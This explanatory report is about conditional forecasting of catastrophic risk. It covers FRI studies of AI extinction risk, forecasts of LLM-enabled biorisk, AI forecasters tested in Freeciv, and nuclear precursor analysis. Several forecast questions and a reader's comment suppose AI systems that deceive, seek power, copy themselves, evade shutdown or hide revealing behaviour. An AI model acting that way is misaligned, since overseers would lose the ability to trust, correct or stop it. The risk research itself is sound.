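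The value 0.0041 is hard to interpret on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of the best possible question, one whose answer would reveal whether extinction happens. That maximum is −P(U) log P(U) − P(not U) log P(not U), which is 0.0729 for a forecaster who puts P(U), the probability of extinction, at 4%. The event's value is 5.6% of the maximum, so learning whether the event happens would remove, on average, that share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

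A question's value depends on how likely the event is as well as how much it would change the forecast. If an event had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the same forecaster's estimate of the risk to 40%, asking about it would be worth only 3.9% of the maximum, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn that it hadn't happened.

Dividing by the maximum also makes it possible to compare people whose initial risk estimates are far apart. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so someone who puts it at 25% has about 70 times as much to learn in absolute terms.

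### Which questions came out on top

The table gives the average share of the maximum for some of the questions. Those marked with an asterisk came from the forecasting sites.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
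| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| An AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| High AI investment, poor signs on safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
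| OpenAI announces it has solved alignment* | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| AI passes a strict Turing test* | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches "intelligence parity" with humans* | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

("Aligned" means that the AI reliably pursues the aims its developers intend.)

The superforecasters rated the interview questions due by 2030 as nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones (p = .025). They rated nine of the 13 interview questions as more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

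The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of them had already passed screening by the same superforecasters, while the popular questions had been selected only for their popularity. One of the two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half, on AI systems that buy goods by themselves, scored 0.02%, worse than most of the popular questions. The other scored 0.26%, about as well as the best of them. Much of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from measuring value and discarding weak questions, which a forecasting site could do without interviewing anyone.

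The question that superforecasters rated highest among those due by 2030 resolves yes if AI systems in any one country do at least one of these things:

- keep 1% of the population from much or all of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for that long
- prevent 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or throw out their votes
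- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

A government that used automated blacklists could meet some of these conditions without any AI acting against its owner's wishes. That may be one reason forecasters disagreed about what a yes would mean.

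The high rating came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%, which works out at 25% of the maximum. The other seven people's ratings averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Without that one answer, the interview questions' advantage would fall from nine-fold to about six-fold. McCaslin and colleagues defend averaging over everyone, arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in the ranking.

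The top question overall requires three things by 2050. AI systems must cause more than a million deaths within a year. A panel of experts must find that no human in control of the systems intended this. Within two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. The question's high rating is unsurprising because such a disaster, with no effective response, is already part of the way to the long-run outcome. It would be a very late warning, and the superforecasters gave the three conditions only a 6% chance of being met.

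The questions that experts found useful resolve even later. On average, they rated questions due between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum and those due by 2030 at 0.63%. If they are right, the questions that can provide feedback this decade are mostly the least useful ones.

Knowing several answers may be more useful than knowing one. Seven of the superforecasters estimated extinction risk for all 16 combinations of four highly rated events: the million deaths, the mass exclusion from basics, the power-seeking AI and the feasible pathogens. If all four happened, their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would fall by about 70%.

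### Two sides that want different evidence

FRI's other search for early questions was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring them closer. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that after eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

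With FRI's staff they produced about 250 ideas for early questions, and gave forecasts on the most promising few dozen. These are the medians for five of them:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
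| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
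| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Concerned | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

(Each median may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row need not fit together exactly.)

The first question, which was the best for narrowing the disagreement, was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how far apart the two would expect to be after learning the answer. For the median pair, the gap would shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

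An early question could in theory do far better. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely. Resolving a question closes a gap like this when people disagree about how likely an event is but agree about its consequences.

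The real participants disagreed about both. On the METR question, the two groups' median probabilities for the event differed by a factor of 25, and so did their medians for the risk if it happened. The result would still help in judging track records, since a yes is 25 times as likely on the concerned group's forecast as on the sceptics', but it would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it above 1%, because that alone would imply a risk above 0.1% today.

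Apart from the METR question, few questions would have shifted both groups' forecasts. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers would solve alignment. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technology, or an AI that people had to shut down because it was seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, thought it very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so they wanted demonstrations. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as humans did with many large mammals. In their view, AI becoming much more capable than people is dangerous unless someone solves alignment first.

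Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the concerned side relies on long arguments because it predicts a break with the past and so can't appeal to precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and took the sceptics' refusal to change their minds as strong evidence against the concerned side's argument.

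Experts and superforecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the conditional trees study, experts said that a lack of aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 would raise extinction risk by half on average, apparently because they pictured a world with unaligned systems. Superforecasters said it would lower the risk by about a fifth, probably because they pictured a world with no AGI at all.

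Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about the five alignment researchers, and was worth 2.43% of the maximum to the median participant. The sceptics' question was about their fellow superforecasters, and was worth 1.15%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mainly reflects trust, since a respected colleague who changes their mind has probably seen something important. But such a question doesn't identify the evidence, so if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds, no one learns from it what to watch for.

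### Early answers

Most of the questions run until 2030 or later. The list of 75 includes a few due in 2026 and 2027, but none of these reached the main survey.

One event from the adversarial collaboration, AI solving new mathematical problems, seems to have happened early. The concerned group gave it a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 20%, but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. By the participants' own earlier account, this should leave their forecasts of catastrophe almost unchanged. As evidence about the risk, it was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic.

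The revenue question is more informative and is so far on course for a yes. It resolves yes if deep learning revenue doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to at least one of four market research firms. Superforecasters gave this a 33% chance and experts 17%. The combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025, but growth has to continue for several more years. The superforecasters said they would multiply their risk estimates by 2.5 on average if the question resolved yes, and the experts by 1.2.

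Some of the other questions could resolve yes for reasons that matter little. The one on deceptive AI resolves yes if investigators find that an AI hid its plans in a costly incident, which would worry many people. But it also resolves yes if a leading laboratory merely reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people interpret such questions according to their existing views, so concerned participants imagine an alarming event while sceptics imagine a technicality.

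Even the detailed rules left gaps. After the Forecasting Research Institute announced the adversarial collaboration, one reader asked whether an AI could meet a criterion for surviving shutdown simply by having its remaining copies start new ones, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres. Breaking in would take a team of human engineers.

### Would a warning raise or lower the risk?

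Most of the highly rated events are warnings, and the experts generally said that a warning would make extinction more likely. Will Aldred questioned this in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study. He argued that although a warning suggests AI is more dangerous than people thought, it could also push companies, governments and the public to act, and so reduce the risk overall. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding behaviour that would give them away. The authors replied that they had wondered about the same thing and wanted to study which kinds of AI behaviour would change how policymakers respond.

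The answer depends partly on what the forecasters were estimating. Rosenberg and colleagues judge from the written explanations that most of their participants considered what they could infer about the world from a warning's arrival, rather than what the warning would do to the risk if everything else stayed the same. They give the example of new AI regulations, which might lower the risk but which governments might pass only because AI had become frightening. A forecaster could then expect a higher risk in a world with the regulations and still support them. Similarly, the experts' answers are compatible with a warning that does some good.

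A question's wording also affects what a yes would imply about risk. The question about a million deaths rules out an effective response, so a yes must be bad news. The expert who proposed the question about mass exclusion also imagined an inadequate response, but the final version left that condition out, so raters had to guess how the world would react.

Forecasts from the adversarial collaboration suggest that people may judge an early AI disaster to either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. One question asked whether AI would kill people in two separate events, with the second killing more than the first. In a version that participants answered in about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if these events happened and 23% if they didn't. In a more carefully worded version that took about an hour, the figures were 17% and 23%. The change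 in wording may explain part of the reversal, but the extra time may also have led people to think about how governments would respond. The sceptics' median rose if the events happened in both versions, to 0.32% and 1.3% respectively.

Readers can therefore use a tree of this kind to judge how worried to be after a warning, but it doesn't show whether a government would make the world safer by publicising a near-disaster, because McCaslin and colleagues did not ask about causes.

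### Do people change their minds as they said they would?

The value of information depends on people's forecasts of how their own opinions would change, and their opinions may not change that way. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94% before any of the rated questions was due. Few of the events on the list would have moved them as far. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the work of thinking through the combinations may have caused the increases.

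Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration also revised their forecasts for reasons that their conditional answers hardly reflected. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them credited growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet the group's median risk estimate was slightly higher if public concern became very high by 2030 (25%) than if it didn't (20.5%). They may have assumed that only something terrible would cause that much concern.

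FRI can test this when the questions resolve by asking the same people for new forecasts and comparing them with the ones they predicted. A good match would show that forecasters know what would change their minds, but not that they were right to change them. Judges can score the forecast that an event will happen, but how much the event bears on extinction risk remains a matter of opinion.

The ratings are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question. All the superforecasters were relaxed about AI and none of these experts was, so the study can't separate the effect of people's views on risk from the effect of their training. FRI's colleagues also did badly at guessing which questions due by 2030 the experts would find informative. The question on AI purchasing, drawn at random from the bottom half, came second in the experts' ratings, so FRI may have discarded some of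 its best questions before the experts saw them.

The method is also labor-intensive. It took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and several hours of work from each superforecaster to rate 23 questions. Experts were happy to propose ideas but much less willing to spend time judging them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews, taking only one or two questions from each, and using language models to help. There is slight evidence that language models could help write the questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where half the participants wrote early questions. The other half rated these along with questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative.

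FRI has put the extinction question and four of the indicators on public forecasting sites. McCaslin and colleagues also invite Metaculus forecasts of extinction given each indicator, which would allow a much larger group to repeat the exercise. To test more directly whether the questions people call informative improve their forecasts, researchers need a subject where the final outcome arrives quickly. FRI has tried conditional trees on baseball games, and McCaslin and colleagues propose comparing those results with the ones on AI.

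## A 2025 study of biological risk: conditional forecasts and how to score them

Nobody can yet tell whether the forecasters who worked on FRI's conditional trees will change their minds as they said they would. A survey on biological risk allows an earlier test, because its main condition came true about two months after the survey closed.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again under thirteen different assumptions about what language models could do, and under some assumptions about safeguards. These are four of the experts' median answers:

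| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's abilities. The fall to 0.4% starts from 1.25%, so it doesn't show how much the experts thought safeguards would help once AI had matched the virologists.

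For the troubleshooting test, participants had to suppose that AI would reach the virologists' level by the first quarter of 2026. The median participant did not expect this until after 2030. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that participants didn't know Seth Donoughe, one of the study's authors, was already giving AI models the test. In April 2025 Donoughe's team at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, published results showing that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level. AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

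The result lets judges immediately score the participants' forecasts of when AI would match the virologists. Someone who had given a 10% chance of this happening by early 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better), and someone who had said 60% would get 0.16. Judges can't score the conditional forecasts yet, but each one commits the participant who made it to a new estimate. An expert who said 0.3% in general and 1.5% if AI passed the test should now say 1.5%, or explain what else has changed.

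The two numbers also imply that the expert gave AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If the chance was 10%, the risk without an early pass must have been about 0.17%, and the expert thought an epidemic would be nine times as likely with an early pass as without one.

### Did the forecasters move to the new number?

FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as the experts had predicted. It does not seem to have published the results.

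The closest evidence comes from a later survey of different people. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, at least four months after o3's result. The respondents' median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. If the earlier experts' conditional forecasts were a good guide, the median should have been around 1.5%.

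This doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment. The middle half of the later answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and with opinions that spread out, the medians of two groups can differ severalfold by chance. A conditional forecast also commits a forecaster only if they learn nothing else that matters. Before the later survey, AI companies had tightened their safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI had raised its rating of the danger. The early pass may also have shown that the test was easier for AI than the experts had thought, which would make passing it a weaker sign of danger.

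An eight-week trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, provides some support for this last explanation. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an AI model could match specialists on a written test without AI measurably helping beginners with laboratory work.

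Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result and asked them again how likely an outbreak in 2028 was. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave conditional forecasts about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the people with AI succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. A repeat trial would therefore be another way to check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. It would also be more direct evidence about the danger than another written test.

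### Half of every pair is void

Researchers can check whether someone moved to 1.5%, but they need outcomes to judge whether 1.5% was right. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk of an epidemic in a country with and without compulsory screening. The country will either require screening or not, so judges can score only one of the two forecasts. The other is void, which means they can never check the full comparison the policymaker wanted.

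It takes about a hundred questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, but more than 2,000 if each question depends on a condition with only a 5% chance of being met.

Forecasters also have less reason to be careful. If judges score a forecast only when its condition is met, the expected Brier penalty for reporting g while believing p falls from (g − p)² to (g − p)² multiplied by the chance of the condition. Reporting p still gives the best expected score, provided the forecaster can't affect whether the condition is met. But saying 30% when you believe 20% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty on an ordinary question and only 0.0005 when the condition has a 5% chance.

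Prediction markets refund bets on conditional questions when the condition isn't met. For example, a trader might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the country adopts screening and then has an epidemic. If the country never adopts screening, the trader gets the 30 cents back. A trader who thinks the contract is worth 40 cents expects to make 10 cents if the condition is met. If the condition has only a 5% chance of being met, the expected profit falls to half a cent, and the money may be tied up for years. Alexander thinks markets have been slow to try conditional questions partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because sports betting attracts more customers.

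Even if the condition is met, seeing no epidemic in 2028 would multiply the odds favoring the 0.3% forecast over the 1.5% forecast by only about 1.012.

### Why the risk given a policy isn't the effect of the policy

A perfectly accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a policymaker. Suppose that the world contains either many people trying to cause an epidemic or only a few. Governments have some idea which is true, and are more likely to pass a screening law if there are many. In both cases the law halves the risk:

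| | Many attackers | Few attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the true situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 70% | 10% |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic with the law | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk without the law | 2% | 0.2% |

1. The chance that there are many attackers and the law passes is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The chance that there are few and it passes is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If the law passes, then, the chance that there are many attackers is 14/22, or 63.6%.
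2. P(epidemic | law) is therefore 0.636 × 1% + 0.364 × 0.1% = 0.67%.
3. If the law doesn't pass, the chance of many attackers is only 6/78, or 7.7%, and P(epidemic | no law) is 0.077 × 2% + 0.923 × 0.2% = 0.34%.
4. If the government imposed the law whatever the situation, the risk would be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%. If it never did, the risk would be 0.56%.

An ideal forecaster would report that the risk is twice as high with the law (0.67%) as without it (0.34%), even though the law cuts the risk in half. More data wouldn't expose an error, because both numbers are the right answers to the questions asked. Statisticians call this confounding, because the number of attackers affects both whether there is a law and how high the risk is.

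The 1.5% in the biological risk study has the same ambiguity. A forecaster who expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but had to imagine it happening by early 2026, may well have imagined faster AI progress of every kind. Part of the increase in forecast risk could therefore come from other AI abilities. TIME's headline suggested that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, which treats the increase as the effect of matching the virologists alone.

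Forecasters can reduce confounding by adding more conditions. If they gave separate forecasts for many attackers and for few, each would correctly show the law halving the risk. Alexander reports that experts at FRI see causal forecasts as combinations of conditional ones like these. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI forecasters. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Someone also has to think of the right variables, and an important one left out will still distort the answer.

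### Choosing by lot

If forecasts influence the decision, forecasters may also have a reason to lie. Researchers have studied this in decision markets, where an organisation uses prediction market prices to help it choose between options.

Suppose an agency plans to adopt whichever of two safeguards, A and B, has the lower forecast chance of failure. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 25% for B. The agency pays a new forecaster for improving the Brier score, and this forecaster knows that the right figures are 30% and 25%. If the forecaster reports those figures, the agency adopts B and pays nothing, because the forecast for B was already right and the one for A is void when A is never tried. If the forecaster reports 30% for A but falsely reports 35% for B, the agency adopts A, the worse safeguard. The forecaster then expects to be paid for an improvement of (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and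 the false forecast for B is never scored.

The agency can prevent this by choosing between A and B at random in, say, one case out of ten and scoring only those cases. The newcomer can then no longer influence which forecast gets a score. Lying about B brings no benefit and worsens the newcomer's expected score by (0.35 − 0.25)² = 0.01 whenever B is chosen. Choosing at random also removes the confounding, because the choice doesn't depend on how many attackers there are. To use more of the data, the agency could instead score every case and give extra weight to those where the chosen option had been unlikely. This restores the incentive to be honest but may leave some of the confounding.

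Any such scheme requires an organisation to sometimes choose the option that looks worse. It might accept this for a training course or a screening procedure that it can try in many laboratories. A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to license all large AI training runs, and doing so once would provide only one outcome.

Active Site's trial is a real example of choosing by lot. The organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, so both halves of each forecaster's pair got a score:

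| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were much closer on both measures, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The superforecasters did little better on the effect of AI, which is the gap between the two columns. Their medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points and the virologists' a gain of 10, while the trial found no gain. (Subtracting the medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected.) The virologists' much larger errors therefore came mostly from misjudging how well beginners would do in general. If everyone in the trial had used AI, its results could not have separated that mistake from a mistake about AI.

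Skill at forecasting the trial was also little evidence of who was right on the larger risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.18% for an outbreak in 2028, not far below the whole group's 0.3%.

### AI forecasters in a world that can be replayed

Companies already sell conditional forecasts made by AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) publishes some on AI risk. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for example, AI models raise their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 when they assume faster progress over the next six months. It is less clear that AI forecasters are good at this. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that FRI had tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. The experts Alexander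 spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't say how it compared with an average smart person. FRI expected better measurements within a few months.

FRI tests causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight one another. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same position. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The computer then plays the game out and scores the answers. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting.

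Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Given information about the change, all nine of the 2025 models they compared made forecasts that were closer to what happened in the altered game than their original forecasts. The average gains were modest, at 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

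Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The content of the condition clearly affected the model's forecasts, but it made them less accurate.

A larger test suggests that overreaction is common. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 475 *Freeciv* worlds and eleven models. They continued the game from each suitable saved position four times: twice unchanged, once with a real change, and once with a placebo change that should make little or no difference. They needed the unchanged games because reloading or editing a game can also alter its random events.

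They then compared the effect each model predicted with the effect that occurred:

Score = 1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects)/(sum of the sizes of the actual effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. In the standard version of the test, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so their errors were more than 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect. They moved their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real changes. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall. Models that made good ordinary forecasts did not reliably forecast effects well, which is a reason not to infer one skill from the other outside the game either.

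Luck explains part of the low scores. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone with complete knowledge of the game would score only 0.39, because random events differ between runs. Researchers could reduce this noise by playing each version many times. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and it happens in 220 of 1,000 runs, researchers can tell from that one question that the forecast was about eight points too high. Lee and colleagues propose this as a next step, but in their published results they score each forecast against a single outcome.

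Replays also produce many disasters. *Freeciv* has wars, conquests and changes of regime that break established trends, and *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses them to study models that are too confident that past patterns will hold. In one analysis of forecasts made 180 to 210 turns ahead, a model gave each civilisation's treasury a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, and about half of them did.

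### How far do the game's results carry over?

Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. Some evidence suggests that the game measures a more general skill. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models that forecast the game well also tended to do well on real questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest game questions, 30 turns ahead, and generally weaker for later ones. But these tests used only ordinary questions, and nobody has shown that models that are better at predicting the effect of 500 gold in the game are also better at predicting the effect of a law.

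Earlier evidence gives reasons to doubt that forecasting skill in one setting carries over to another. The St Louis rain forecasters were well calibrated for single gauges but not for the area around them. *Freeciv* also has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that follow set routines, whereas people look for ways round a law once it passes. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not transfer to opponents who adapt.

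A failure in the game may be less telling than it seems, because the models may know less about *Freeciv* than about real governments. When Li and colleagues gave one model extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, it scored 0.13, which is better than predicting no effect. Failure could still be more telling than success, since a model that can't recognise a placebo in a simple world may not deserve trust in a complicated one. Trials like Active Site's could help show how much a failure in the game matters, because they measure effects on real people, and researchers could ask the same models to forecast both the trials and the game.

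## Near misses at nuclear reactors and incident reports for AI

Since 1970, only one American commercial reactor has suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Regulators can learn very little about the risk by counting such rare accidents, and they cannot rerun a nuclear power station until more occur, as researchers can with a computer game. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies events that went part of the way to an accident and estimates how close each one came.

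### How the NRC rates a near miss

A review committee recommended studying such events in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats, if more things had gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts find and rate precursors:

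1. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. A national laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump, and screens out about 85% of them.
2. If a remaining report looks serious enough, analysts turn to a computer model of that plant. The model contains event trees, which start with something going wrong and split at each safety system into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. Adding up the paths that end in core damage gives the total.
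3. The analysts change the model to match the event. Whatever started the trouble gets a probability of 1, and so does the failure of any equipment that really failed. Equipment that worked generally keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The result is the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance of core damage given what went wrong. If a safety system was out of order but nothing happened that required it, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

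An event is a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. (The first threshold is higher at some plants, to keep out routine shutdowns.)

The third step keeps analysts from treating a lucky escape as proof of safety. If a backup generator starts during a power cut, they still count the chance that it could have failed to start.

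### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds of over 100 miles an hour damaged all six lines that brought outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered its safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

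For NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), analysts set the loss of power and the clogged strainer to certain. They also assumed that nobody could have restored outside power within 12 hours. These were the main ways the event could still have ended in core damage:

| What else would have had to go wrong | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators and both steam-driven cooling pumps fail | 0.023% | 35.2% |
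| Both generators fail, and operators can't vent the reactor's containment | 0.0094% | 14.6% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.0061% | 9.5% |
| Both generators fail, and operators don't declare the emergency that brings in portable equipment | 0.0048% | 7.5% |
| A generator works, but several later cooling systems fail | 0.0041% | 6.4% |
| A generator works, but both steam-driven pumps fail and operators don't lower the reactor's pressure | 0.0034% | 5.3% |
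| All other sequences | about 0.014% | 21.5% |

These add up to about 0.065%. The official figure is higher, at 0.08% (1 in 1,250), because it averages over the uncertainty in the failure rates. The 90% range runs from 0.01% to 0.2%. Without the portable pumps and generators, the figure would have been 0.78%. However, the analysts had little data on how reliable this equipment was, and they used placeholder values for the chance that staff would make mistakes with it.

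The NRC programme that rates operators' failings did not assess the event at Duane Arnold because inspectors had found no significant violation, according to Hunter (2021) in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*. The separate precursor programme nevertheless gave the event its highest rating of the year, and the NRC (2021) described the analysis in an information notice. A system that recorded only harm or broken rules would have missed the event.

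### From single events to a yearly total

The ratings also provide a rough check on the risk models. Suppose each type of event happens f times per reactor per year and leads to core damage with probability p. The expected rate of core damage is then the sum of f × p over all types. If analysts add up p for the events that actually happened in a year and divide by the number of reactor-years, the result should on average equal that sum. They get a new figure every year, even if core damage happens only once in centuries.

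Travers (1999), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, compared this index with the plants' own risk studies. From 1992 to 1998 the index averaged 1.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, while the studies' predictions averaged 6.2 in 100,000. At those rates, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core-damage accident about every 830 years according to the index and about every 160 years according to the studies. Travers called the two figures consistent to within an order of magnitude but said that the index could not verify the studies. The index can count some risks twice and leave out others, and its value varied by a factor of 65 over those seven years.

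Each rating is in effect a forecast, so the ratings can also be checked against accidents. The NRC lists 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, and their probabilities add up to 0.96, so about one accident would be expected. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out. The probabilities of the 16 significant precursors from 1980 to 2002 add up to only 0.06, and no accident happened in that period. There were no more significant precursors through the end of 2024.

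This is encouraging but weak evidence. Almost three-quarters of the 0.96 comes from two events, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama (rated 40%) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (rated 30%). The analysts also worked with hindsight. The first precursor study began in 1979 and appeared in 1982, according to SAI, a contractor that did much of it. Even if the ratings for the 1970s had all been ten times too high, there would still have been roughly a 10% chance of an accident.

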